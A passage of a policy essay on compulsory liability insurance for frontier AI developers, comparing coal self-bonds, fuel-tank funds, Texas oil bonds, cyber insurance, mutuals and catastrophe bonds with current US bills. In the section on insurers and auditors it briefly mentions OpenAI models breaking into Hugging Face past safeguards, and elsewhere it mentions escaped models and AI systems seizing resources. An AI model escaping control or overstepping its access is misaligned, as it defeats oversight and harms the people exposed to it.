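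An AI regulator would struggle to make the same calculation. The FAA can work out where a failing rocket might come down and how many people live there, but no one has a comparable method for finding the 1-in-10-million loss from a new AI model. Estimates would probably differ by many billions of dollars.

The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* lets a space launch company "obtain liability insurance or demonstrate financial responsibility". A company that chooses the second option must explain in detail how it would pay claims, 60 days before the launch instead of the usual 30. Insurance remains the most common method, and the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page describes it as the preferred one. Rocket companies, like reactor owners, may find it easier to buy a policy than to persuade a regulator that they could pay claims without one.

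The FAA also looks more closely at cash than the EPA does. If a policy has a deductible (a kind of retention), the company must put that amount in escrow or show that it has money no one else has a claim to. A similar rule would be a useful check on an AI developer such as Anthropic, which has promised to spend far more on computing than it has in cash.

Launch insurers have limited power once a policy begins. If a company breaks the terms, the insurer may deny it cover, but must still protect others named in the policy, such as contractors and the government. The insurer also cannot cancel the policy early without the FAA's approval. These limits suit rocket launches, because an insurer can examine the rocket beforehand and the main danger soon passes. But an AI developer may change its model many times during a one-year policy. An insurer bound by the same cancellation rule could not quickly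 withdraw cover if the developer released a much riskier version.

### Self-bonds and the coal bankruptcies

Coal mining provides evidence of what happens when a regulator relies on a company's own finances. Federal law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to show in advance that the money will be available. A company can buy a surety bond, under which another firm promises to pay if the company does not, or put up collateral such as cash or land. States may also accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay.

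The federal coal regulator, the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), set the minimum standards in 1983. Its *Self-Bonding* rule requires a company to have operated for at least five years and to have a credit rating of A or better, at least $10 million of tangible net worth, or at least $20 million of fixed assets. Under the current version in the eCFR, a company without the rating must also have total liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth and current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities.

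The rule also limits self-bonds to a quarter of the company's tangible net worth in the United States. Under that limit, an AI developer with $100 billion of tangible net worth there could still self-bond $25 billion, which is more than Trout thinks any company can buy from insurers.

A company that stops meeting the test has 90 days to replace its self-bonds with something safer, and must do so when it is least able to get outside backing. Suppose a coal company has $4 billion of tangible net worth and $1 billion of self-bonds, the maximum allowed. Coal prices then fall and its net worth drops to $2 billion. It must now get a surety company to guarantee the whole $1 billion or find the collateral itself. Surety companies can see that its business is failing, so they will charge a high price or ask for cash it doesn't have.

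A regulator may then be reluctant to demand more money. OSMRE officials quoted by EHS Daily Advisor said it could be difficult to make a struggling operator provide more without driving it out of business. If the operator closed, the state would have to restore the land with whatever money it could recover.

The three largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had $2.3 billion of self-bonds, according to *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by WORC, which campaigned against the practice. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) puts the total at about $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. Even the lower figure was large compared with the roughly $10.2 billion in financial assurances of every kind that regulators held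 for coal mines two years later, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO.

Wyoming Public Media (2018) reported that the clean-up bill "nearly fell on taxpayer shoulders". Bankruptcy did not automatically leave the mines abandoned, because a bankrupt company can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. But the states would have had very little protection if the companies had shut down.

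In August 2016 OSMRE advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds. GAO later suggested that Congress consider abolishing them, because regulators found it hard to judge a company's finances, decide whether it still qualified and replace the bond when it did not. In *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016), GAO compared coal mining with other mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that, of these, only coal companies could rely on a self-bond.

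The coal companies failed together because they all sold the same product. AI developers could also run into financial trouble together if an accident damaged their shared reputation. A balance-sheet test based on last year's accounts would miss this danger, and 90 days would be far too long to wait for a replacement if claims arrived as revenue fell.

### Fuel tanks

Evidence from petrol stations suggests that insurers can reduce accidents by charging according to risk. Owners of underground fuel tanks must be able to pay for cleaning up leaks, and many states set up public funds to help them. These funds often charged the owner of an old, rusting tank no more than the owner of a new one.

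Michigan's fund ran out of money in the mid-1990s, and station owners had to turn to private insurers. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) analysed leaks at individual sites over 14 years and estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent. Over eight years, Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks and over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm.

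These figures work out at about $130,000 a leak. If replacing an old tank lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 4 to 1 per cent, an insurer that prices accurately would charge about $3,900 a year less, whereas a public fund with a flat fee would charge the same. Yin and colleagues attribute the improvement to owners closing or replacing tanks that were likely to leak, which the lower premium should encourage.

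The study measures reported leaks, so part of the fall could reflect owners becoming less willing to look for and report them. An owner who expects a generous public fund to pay has more reason to report an old leak than one who fears a higher premium. The study also covers only one state and a simple technology. An insurer can learn a lot about a tank's risk from its age and construction, but very little about how dangerous an AI model is from the model's age.

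The study also compares private insurance with subsidised public insurance, not with self-insurance. A rich oil company that paid for its own leaks would save the same $3,900 a year by replacing the tank, even without an insurer. The Michigan result is therefore a good argument against a public fund that charges every AI developer the same fee, but much weaker evidence that a developer able to pay for its own accidents would become safer by buying insurance.

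### Texas oil and gas producers

A study of Texas covered the whole oil industry, from tiny producers to very large ones. When an oil well stops producing, its owner should plug it so that oil and salt water do not leak into the groundwater. But a small company could take the profits, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug the well. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring all producers to post a bond or equivalent security, which many had previously avoided by paying a small fee.

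Boomhower (2019) examined the effects of the bond requirement in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, using state records on Texas producers. Companies became subject to the requirement at different times, depending on when their yearly registration was due for renewal, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet.

In the working-paper version, Boomhower estimated that the rule drove about 6 per cent of producers out of the industry almost immediately. These producers were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the companies that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut oil production by about 4 per cent on average, while the largest fifth, which produced most of the oil, did not change their output. Environmental outcomes among small firms improved substantially, and larger companies with better records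 took over most of the wells that changed hands.

This is what Shavell's theory predicts. The small producers had been able to leave part of their costs to the state, and the bond made them pay more of those costs in advance. A large company already expected to plug its own wells, because it had too much to lose by going bankrupt. Texas also required a bond of only $250,000 from a company with 100 or more wells, which might be a lot for a family business but was very little compared with a major oil company's other expenses.

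A similar rule for AI might lead startups to sell their work to richer rivals. Victims would then be more likely to receive compensation, as in Texas. But the richest developers also build many of the most capable models, so moving work to them would not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely.

The result could be different if the requirement were large enough to threaten a rich company. Boomhower's large producers did not face a bond worth half their assets, so the study does not show how they would have reacted to one. A developer with $40 billion that could cause a $200 billion disaster is closer to the small Texas producer than to the large one. A bond could change its behaviour in the same way only if someone were willing to guarantee a substantial part of the $200 billion.

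### Environmental insurance in China

The Michigan and Texas rules mostly affected small businesses. Studies of environmental liability insurance at larger companies in China have had less encouraging results. The Chinese government began promoting this insurance in 2007 and later pushed companies in some highly polluting industries to buy it.

In *New Evidence of Moral Hazard*, Chen, Ding, Lou and Song (2022) found that the environmental performance of publicly listed Chinese companies got worse after they bought environmental liability insurance. This looks like moral hazard, since a company with hundreds of millions of dollars would normally have to pay for a spill itself.

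Insurance may not have caused all of the decline. A company that planned to expand a dirty factory would have more reason to buy cover than one that planned to close it, and its pollution might have risen anyway. Chinese insurers and courts also work differently from American ones. Still, these companies resemble AI developers more than petrol stations do, because they had substantial assets to lose before they bought insurance.

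The results differ from Michigan's partly because of what the insurance replaced. Michigan's station owners had relied on a public fund that hardly penalised carelessness, and their new insurers did penalise it. The Chinese companies had been paying for much of their own harm before insurers took over the bill. An AI developer that could cover its own losses would be in the Chinese companies' position, so Shavell's warning about insurers that cannot observe care would apply to it.

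### Large employers that insure themselves

Workers' compensation should provide a more direct comparison, because large employers choose between insuring and self-insuring against the same injuries. Most American employers must be able to pay benefits to injured workers, but states generally let financially strong employers pay those benefits themselves instead of buying a policy.

A self-insured employer has a clear incentive to prevent injuries. If it had 1,000 injuries a year that cost $20,000 each, preventing a tenth of them would save it $2 million. A small insured company saves much less per injury prevented, because its premium depends largely on the average record of its industry. A bigger company's premium depends more on its own record, so a large insured employer keeps more of the savings.

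There is some evidence that companies do more to prevent injuries when they bear the cost. Ruser (1991), in *Workers' Compensation and Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, studied American manufacturing plants and found that injury rates rose when states increased benefits, but rose less at larger plants. Higher benefits may lead workers to report more injuries, while also giving employers that pay the cost more reason to prevent them. If so, making a large company pay for the harm it causes may improve safety more than having an insurer involved.

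A simple comparison of insured and self-insured employers could mislead. States let only companies with sound finances self-insure, and those with few injuries have the most to gain from leaving an insurer that charges them for other companies' accidents. Self-insured employers could therefore look safer even if self-insurance had no effect. A better test would compare the same employers before and after they switched.

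Even a clear result would apply better to an AI developer's everyday mistakes than to a catastrophe. An employer with 1,000 injuries a year can see which machines hurt people and whether a new guard helps, but an AI developer has few or no catastrophes to learn from.

Self-insured employers can also fail to pay. Coal companies owe benefits to miners disabled by black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust, and may self-insure with the federal Department of Labor's permission. According to a federal notice reprinted as InsuranceNewsNet's *Black Lung Benefits Act*, the department did not traditionally require enough security to cover everything a company was likely to owe. It treated a company's size as evidence that it could pay, and usually asked for security worth 3 to 15 years of payments on claims it had already granted. Black lung can take many years to develop, so a company may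 owe far more to miners who have not yet claimed.

Alpha Natural Resources, one of the three coal giants that went bankrupt with large self-bonds, had also self-insured for black lung, as had Patriot Coal and James River Coal. Their bankruptcies shifted $865 million in liabilities to a taxpayer-backed federal trust fund, according to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Black Lung Benefits Program GAO Report Fact Sheet* (2020). After the companies failed, outside insurers would have remained responsible for the claims they covered. That is a good reason to require even a very rich developer to buy insurance, whether or not the insurer can make the developer safer.

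## Proposals for compulsory cover of frontier AI developers

A law that made rich AI developers buy insurance would have to stop them from insuring through companies they own, or from showing a regulator their accounts instead of buying cover, as ship owners can. Trout's 2025 article compares a mandate that allows these alternatives with one that bans them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he finished the research before he joined and the company did not pay for it. A mandate would probably bring AIUC business, but Trout would prefer the insurer to be a non-profit mutual without competitors, which could leave AIUC with little to sell.

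### A shallow mandate and a deep one

Trout's shallow mandate would cover many companies, including businesses that only use AI. Each would have to carry about $100 million of liability insurance against many kinds of harm, much of it small and frequent. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and almost any insurer would qualify, including a pure captive.

Google could comply with a compulsory cover law by having its captive, an insurer it owns, write the policy without any outside inspection. Anthropic could fund a $100 million captive from about 13 hours' revenue. If the law barred captives but changed nothing else, both companies would have to buy ordinary policies. However, Trout expects several large insurers to compete for this business, so no single insurer would have much leverage.

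Trout also expects most insurers under this mandate to wait for claims instead of doing much research, as insurers often do in a new market. They would almost certainly exclude biological weapons and power grid failures if the law let them. Forbidding those exclusions would help a little, but an insurer with only $100 million at stake would not study such disasters very hard. One insider told Trout that at worst the research would land on "someone's already crowded desk".

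The deep mandate applies only to the few frontier developers and covers only named catastrophes. These might include critical infrastructure failures, widespread failures of AI agents, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Each developer must carry at least $2 billion of cover. The insurer must have a high financial strength rating and cannot be a pure captive.

A rich developer would then have few ways to avoid an outside insurer. It might pay a highly rated insurer to issue the policy while its own captive reinsured nearly all of the risk, an arrangement called fronting. The law would have to forbid that too. The developer might also move its most advanced work abroad. Otherwise it would have to accept the insurer's terms or stop. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $183 million in revenue for every day it stopped. If only one insurer sold the cover,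 the developer would also have no rival offer. In the formula for leverage, V would be enormous and A would be zero.

### The price of $2 billion of cover

Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would have a rate on line (the premium as a share of the policy limit) of 6 to 10 per cent. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. A $2 billion policy may not be available and could well cost more than 10 per cent, so the figures below are only a rough guide. They assume that Anthropic keeps earning at its third-quarter 2026 rate of about $67 billion a year.

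| | At 6 per cent | At 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | $120 million | $200 million |
| Yearly chance of a full claim at which average claims equal the premium | 6 per cent | 10 per cent |
| The same chance if the insurer expects to spend half the premium on claims | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Premium as a share of Anthropic's revenue | 0.18 per cent | 0.30 per cent |
| Share of a $100 billion loss that the policy would pay | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |

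Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 per cent of the premiums they collect, according to Trout, so these prices would allow for a full $2 billion claim about once every 20 to 33 years. If such a claim actually occurred once in 100 years, claims would average $20 million a year and the developer would pay six to ten times that, mostly because insurers know so little about the risk.

Anthropic could easily afford the premium, so a discount for safe behaviour would hardly influence it. If a precaution cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $10 million a year in claims. The discount could therefore be no more than $10 million, even if the insurer passed on the whole saving.

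Even without the discount, a developer rich enough to pay the other $98 billion would save $490 million a year by taking the precaution. A developer with only $20 billion to lose would save $100 million, or $110 million with the discount, which is still less than a quarter of what the precaution is worth. The policy would at least create very little moral hazard, because it would cover only 2 per cent of the richer developer's loss.

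The deep mandate therefore depends on what the insurer demands rather than what it charges. An insurer that spent half the premium on inspection, as boiler insurers did, would have $60 million to $100 million a year for each developer, compared with at most $4.5 million on a policy the size of OpenAI's reported cover. The larger budget could pay for a large team of well-paid specialists, and the developer would have to let them in.

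### Where the cover could come from

Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. Five developers with $2 billion of cover each would expose insurers to $10 billion of losses in return for $600 million to $1 billion a year in premiums. One full claim would use up two to three years of premiums from all five developers, and a fault that several developers shared could lead to more than one such claim. Boiler insurers, by contrast, could cover the losses from a bad explosion with the premiums on thousands of sound boilers. If a law required $2 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, the law could shut down frontier AI development, which Trout calls "a pyrrhic victory", though Congress would more likely suspend the law.

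Trout's preferred remedy is for the developers to form a mutual. If five of them each put in $400 million, it could pay one full claim on its first day. For Anthropic, $400 million is a little over two days' revenue, so rich developers could provide this much cover even if no insurer would. A mutual would return any surplus to its members, and they could lend it engineers who understand the technology, as nuclear operators do for theirs. In his 2026 article, Trout suggests that the government could encourage a mutual just by expressing approval. A federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, though it would not protect a mutual that arbitrarily excluded a rival developer.

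If the developers failed to cooperate, Trout would have the government make insurers form a pool, called a joint underwriting association, and share the risk. The $10 billion of cover in the example is less than 1 per cent of American insurers' surplus, but that surplus also protects their other customers, who gain nothing from insuring a developer. Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual, prevent fewer losses and have worse relations with developers. He wants the government to threaten to create a pool mainly so that developers will form a mutual instead.

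Neither a mutual nor a pool with a $2 billion limit would cover most of a $100 billion disaster. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a government layer, modelled on nuclear insurance, for losses that the private market cannot absorb. It cites a July 2026 report by 37 authors from AIUC, the broker Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, and other organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The report suggests that developers and their insurers bear roughly the first $500 million of a loss. An industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars would pay next, and the government would cover losses beyond that.

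If the fund held $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would leave $79.5 billion for the government to cover. With a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent, that cover would be worth almost $400 million a year. If the government provided this cover for free, it would be subsidising the developers' most dangerous work. It could instead charge each of five developers about $80 million a year, and more if their safeguards were poor. Trout likes the idea of charging for such a layer but admits that nobody has worked out how to set the price.

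CSIS wants Congress to design the government layer now but wait for better data before starting it. The law would have to define an AI catastrophe and name an official to declare one. Otherwise the parties could spend years in court, as the drug company Merck and its insurers did over whether the NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war. They settled that dispute, which involved about $1.4 billion, more than six years after the attack.

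The paper's other proposals are mostly about information. CSIS would have NIST, the federal standards agency, collect anonymous reports of AI incidents, as pilots report near misses, and would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. State insurance commissioners would study the new AI exclusions together and make insurers declare which policies cover AI. Governments would license private organisations to check AI systems. These steps could make insurance cheaper and easier to find, but none would make a rich developer buy it. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the licensing plan, sponsored the paper.

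Some insurance scholars doubt that the market needs this much help. CSIS quotes Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who predicted in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is likely to develop. Their prediction seems plausible for policies of $25 million or $50 million, but less so for $2 billion policies against catastrophes insurers now exclude.

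### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also get cover from investors. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that Alphabet's captive reportedly used for earthquakes. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets and pay out if a defined AI disaster occurred. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he might gain from such a market.

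Reti and Weil guess that investors in the catastrophe bonds would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. Such investors want a return of several times the expected loss, especially for poorly understood risks. Reti and Weil multiply the expected loss by four to six and then add the expected loss itself, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could raise roughly $350 million to $500 million.

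That would pay at most 0.5 per cent of a $100 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by laws making the bonds compulsory. At their prices, a $2 billion bond would cost $200 million to $280 million a year, somewhat more than Trout's range for insurance. But the money would be set aside from the start, whereas an insurer might run out after a disaster.

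Each developer's coupon would depend partly on its score in a new safety index, which independent assessors would compile. The difference in price would be small. If a developer had a $100 million share of the bonds, and its coupon were 10 per cent with an excellent score and 14 per cent with a poor one, the poor score would cost it an extra $4 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about half an hour. Investors might have more influence by refusing to buy bonds from a developer that would not disclose its tests or admit auditors, but only if the law required the developer to sell bonds.

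The definition of a disaster is the hardest part to write. A court judgment would accurately test whether a developer was responsible, but victims might wait years for the money. Payment after a measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a certain amount of resources, would be quick, but the event might not be a real catastrophe. A third version would pay when losses across the industry passed a threshold, though careful developers would then share the cost of harm caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after a measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

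Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because events such as an earthquake in Japan have little to do with their other investments. But an AI disaster could make technology shares fall at the same time as the bonds lost their value. Reti and Weil argue that a failed bond sale would be a useful warning that the risk was higher than people thought. It might be, but investors could also stay away because they already owned too many AI shares or did not trust the bond's definition of a disaster.

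### Insurers or auditors

Many legislators would rather have private auditors check developers than require insurance. In the model that Fathom promotes, a government sets safety goals and licenses independent verification organisations to judge whether developers meet them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay these organisations. An auditor that failed a developer might lose that developer's business to a more lenient auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold securities could shop for a favourable credit rating in the same way.

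Weil would have insurers decide which developers to approve, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay for the harm. The testing company Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical equipment could cause fires in the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but the arrangement still works because the people who might be hurt are usually the customers choosing the product. People harmed by an escaped AI model may not be customers of any AI developer. American car insurers have to pay when a driver they cover hits a pedestrian, so they fund tests of how well cars avoid pedestrians, even though the pedestrians may not be their customers.

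Under Weil's plan, the government would decide how much cover developers needed and check that insurers could pay, but it would not have to assess the models itself. An insurer, which could hire the same experts as an auditor, would look at how much computing power a developer had used in training, how the model did in safety tests and how widely available it was. A major new training run, or a decision to publish a model for anyone to download, would trigger a new assessment. Developers that were hard to assess would pay more, which would give them a reason to share more information.

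This is a good argument for frequent harms, because a lenient insurer soon loses money on its mistakes, but it is weaker for rare ones. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a $2 billion claim. An insurer should then charge at least $40 million a year, but a lenient rival charges $30 million. The rival has about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, and it will probably look like the better business until one occurs.

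Weil admits that the premium will not reflect extreme catastrophes. If a loss is big enough to bankrupt the insurer, the insurer cannot pay the full damages either, so it has no more at stake than an auditor would. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some government oversight for the worst dangers. Other developers could also have to pay a share of the damages from a catastrophe, as reactor owners do. Courts could award extra damages after a near miss. If a lapse had a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm but caused none, the extra damages might be $100 million.

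Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary claims often prevent catastrophes too. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got past the kind of safeguards that would also be needed to prevent a much worse escape. The argument seems right for computer security and monitoring AI agents, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone make one might not cause any small accidents first.

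CSIS replies that licensed auditors would be more independent than the credit-rating agencies were. Bills in Connecticut and Ohio would bar auditors' staff from working for the companies they audit or owning shares in them, and an insurer that relied on an audit would still have its own money at stake. The bills would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the developer would still choose the auditor. CSIS's argument also depends on the developer having an insurer with a lot to lose, and a rich developer may not have one unless the law requires it.

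### What happened with cyber insurance

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials and the insurance industry hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their policies every year, much faster than Congress could pass laws.

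The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security. Insurers relied mostly on questionnaires, and a company that encrypted its data badly could give the same answer as one that encrypted it well. Because insurers could not tell good security from bad, most based prices on a customer's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security might therefore pay the same premium as before. Hackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to new ones, and a rise in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

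Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, with even less data and systems that are harder to assess. They think governments should require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to act.

Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on a few precautions to require, such as multi-factor authentication. He also argues that crude pricing can be useful. If a premium rises with a developer's sales, the developer pays more as its technology spreads and might expand more slowly.

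That effect would be negligible for the richest developers. If the premium on Trout's $2 billion policy grew in line with Anthropic's sales, every extra $1 billion of revenue would raise it by only $1.8 million to $3 million. For the premium to reach even 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at a 10 per cent rate, the policy would need a limit of about $34 billion, well above the $20 billion ceiling on commercial cover.

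Cyber insurance is also a less discouraging precedent for the deep mandate than for the shallow one. An insurer with five customers, each paying more than $100 million a year, could inspect them all instead of relying on questionnaires. It would still need to understand what it found, and most people who could explain it work for the developers.

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, had already questioned how well insurers control risk. As Trout summarises its argument, insurers often fail to limit moral hazard, charge too little in order to win customers, or encourage customers to tick boxes and hide information. Competition can also discourage prevention. If an insurer spends $20 million making a developer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that developer a lower price the following year.

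Trout designed the deep mandate partly to meet these objections. The developer would have no rival insurer to join and could not drop its cover once it had become safer. Trout adds that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses. Their criticism therefore counts mainly against the shallow mandate.

Insurers' record of pricing catastrophes is mixed. Trout reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once every 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report had estimated once every 20,000. Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they had planned for pandemics, but business-interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers do best with dangers they already have in mind. He therefore wants the law to name the catastrophes and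 require insurers to search regularly for new ones.

### Who controls the insurer

A mutual's members would own the insurer that had to discipline them, and they might prefer weak rules. Suppose a rule would cost each of five members $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe in the industry from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The rule would cost $1 billion a year in total and prevent an average of $4 billion of harm. But if the mutual covered only the first $2 billion of losses, the rule would reduce its claims by an average of $80 million a year, or $16 million per member, compared with the $200 million each would spend.

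If the law limited a developer's liability to its insurance, the members would vote against the rule. Without that limit, each would also avoid paying up to $784 million a year in damages out of its own funds, so the richest would probably vote in favour. Trout notes that limiting liability would make cover cheaper, but in this example a limit of $2 billion would be far too low.

Trout gives another reason an insurer without competitors might become lenient. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping the usual standard of care low, and might even oppose research showing that developers could do better. It would still want the worst developer to catch up with the others. Strict liability would remove this problem because a developer would pay for the harm regardless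 of how careful its rivals were.

An outside insurer might instead be too strict. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine on any terms, and the deep mandate would turn a similar refusal into a ban on the developer's work. Weil is not troubled if a company slows down because it cannot afford the premium, since the price would steer it away from work that is too dangerous. That is reasonable if the price reflects the danger, but an insurer may charge a lot, or refuse, because it doesn't understand the risk.

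An insurer that could set its own price would usually have little reason to stop a release. If a new model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim, the insurer could cover its extra average losses by charging $2 million more a year. It would be more likely to refuse cover if a regulator held premiums down. Congress could copy the rule that nuclear plant owners need only buy cover available on reasonable terms, but then a developer could challenge any condition it disliked in court.

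The mandate would be much harder for smaller developers to afford. CSIS reports that a federal bill drafted in June 2026 would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company just above that threshold would spend 24 to 40 per cent of its revenue on Trout's $2 billion policy. Trout suggests requiring less cover from companies that do less. But if this company paid the same share of revenue as Anthropic, it would buy only about $10 million to $20 million of cover. That would be almost useless if its model could cause the same catastrophe.

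Letting companies use captives would not help these smaller rivals, because the largest developers would insure themselves while a start-up that could neither fund a captive nor find an insurer would have to stop. Trout therefore argues that banning captives would protect competition as well as safety. A mutual could also protect competition if it had to admit every developer, but established members might still write rules that suited their own practices.

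### Cover is worth little if nobody is liable

If courts rarely hold developers liable for what their models do, the insurer behind a $2 billion policy will rarely have to pay claims and will have little reason to prevent harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had suggested that insurance could work without liability.

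Uncertain liability can also lead insurers to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe large enough to use up a $2 billion policy, and a 25 per cent chance that a court would then hold the developer liable. The insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year in claims. Safeguards that halved the chance of a catastrophe would save it $5 million. Lawyers who reduced the chance of losing in court from 25 to 10 per cent would save it $6 million. If the developer were always liable, the safeguards would save $20 million and the lawyers nothing.

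In cyber insurance, according to Trout, lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes prevented investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes. He compares this to workers' compensation, which made employers responsible for injuries in the 1910s. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers were among those working to reduce them, but machines and factories also changed a great deal in those years.

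The ALI Adviser's *insurability and liability for ai caused harms* warns that widening liability, as strict liability does, would make it substantially more expensive to compensate injured people through insurance. This matters more for everyday accidents, where victims may already have health or property insurance, than for the rare catastrophes covered by Trout's deep mandate.

### What current laws and bills require

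Most American laws and bills on frontier AI rely on disclosure and audits. The table also shows how they treat liability or insurance. The details of SB 1047 come from Schwarcz and Wolff's article, and those of SB 53 from their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. CSIS describes the other state measures, and Weil describes the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Main requirement | Liability or insurance | Status |
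|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety rules for frontier models | Would have made some developers liable for harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Reports on risks and safeguards | Does not focus on liability, and limits financial penalties to $1 million | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Third-party audits | Audit results have no set legal effect | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Third-party audits, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Audit results have no set legal effect | Signed in July 2026 |
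| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Voluntary checks by licensed organisations | Passing can help a company in court | Signed in June 2026, with a pilot from July 2027 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Checks by licensed organisations | Passing makes a company much harder to sue | In committee in August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Audits of the largest developers by licensed organisations | Would need an amendment to link audits to insurance | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
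| Anthropic's draft bill | Assessments by registered evaluators | Preserves state common law on liability | Under revision in October 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, that draft required developers to disclose information about their models and obtain outside audits, and barred them from punishing whistleblowers. CSIS adds that the draft set fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes, so the fine would be a much smaller threat than losing insurance under the deep mandate.

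Anthropic's own bill became public in October 2026. It would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This does not answer Weil's objection, because a developer could pay a strict evaluator in full and hire a different one next time. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, whereas the FRONTIER Act would.

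Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs says this threshold does not free companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). After safety advocates objected to the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

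Anthropic's draft would leave state liability law in place, preserving the lawsuits that give developers a reason to insure. But Hashim reports that both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws aimed at frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States might therefore be unable to require frontier developers to carry insurance.

Ohio's bill could weaken insurers in a different way, by reducing companies' need for liability insurance. A company that passed the check could lose a lawsuit over the risks the check covered only if there were clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the checkers. California's SB 813 would also have protected companies that passed a check, but Weil reports that the bill failed.

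Weil wants Congress to add compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act, which already requires the largest developers to submit to outside audits. The amendment would have to specify who may provide the insurance. If it allowed captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, Google could buy its cover from its own subsidiary.
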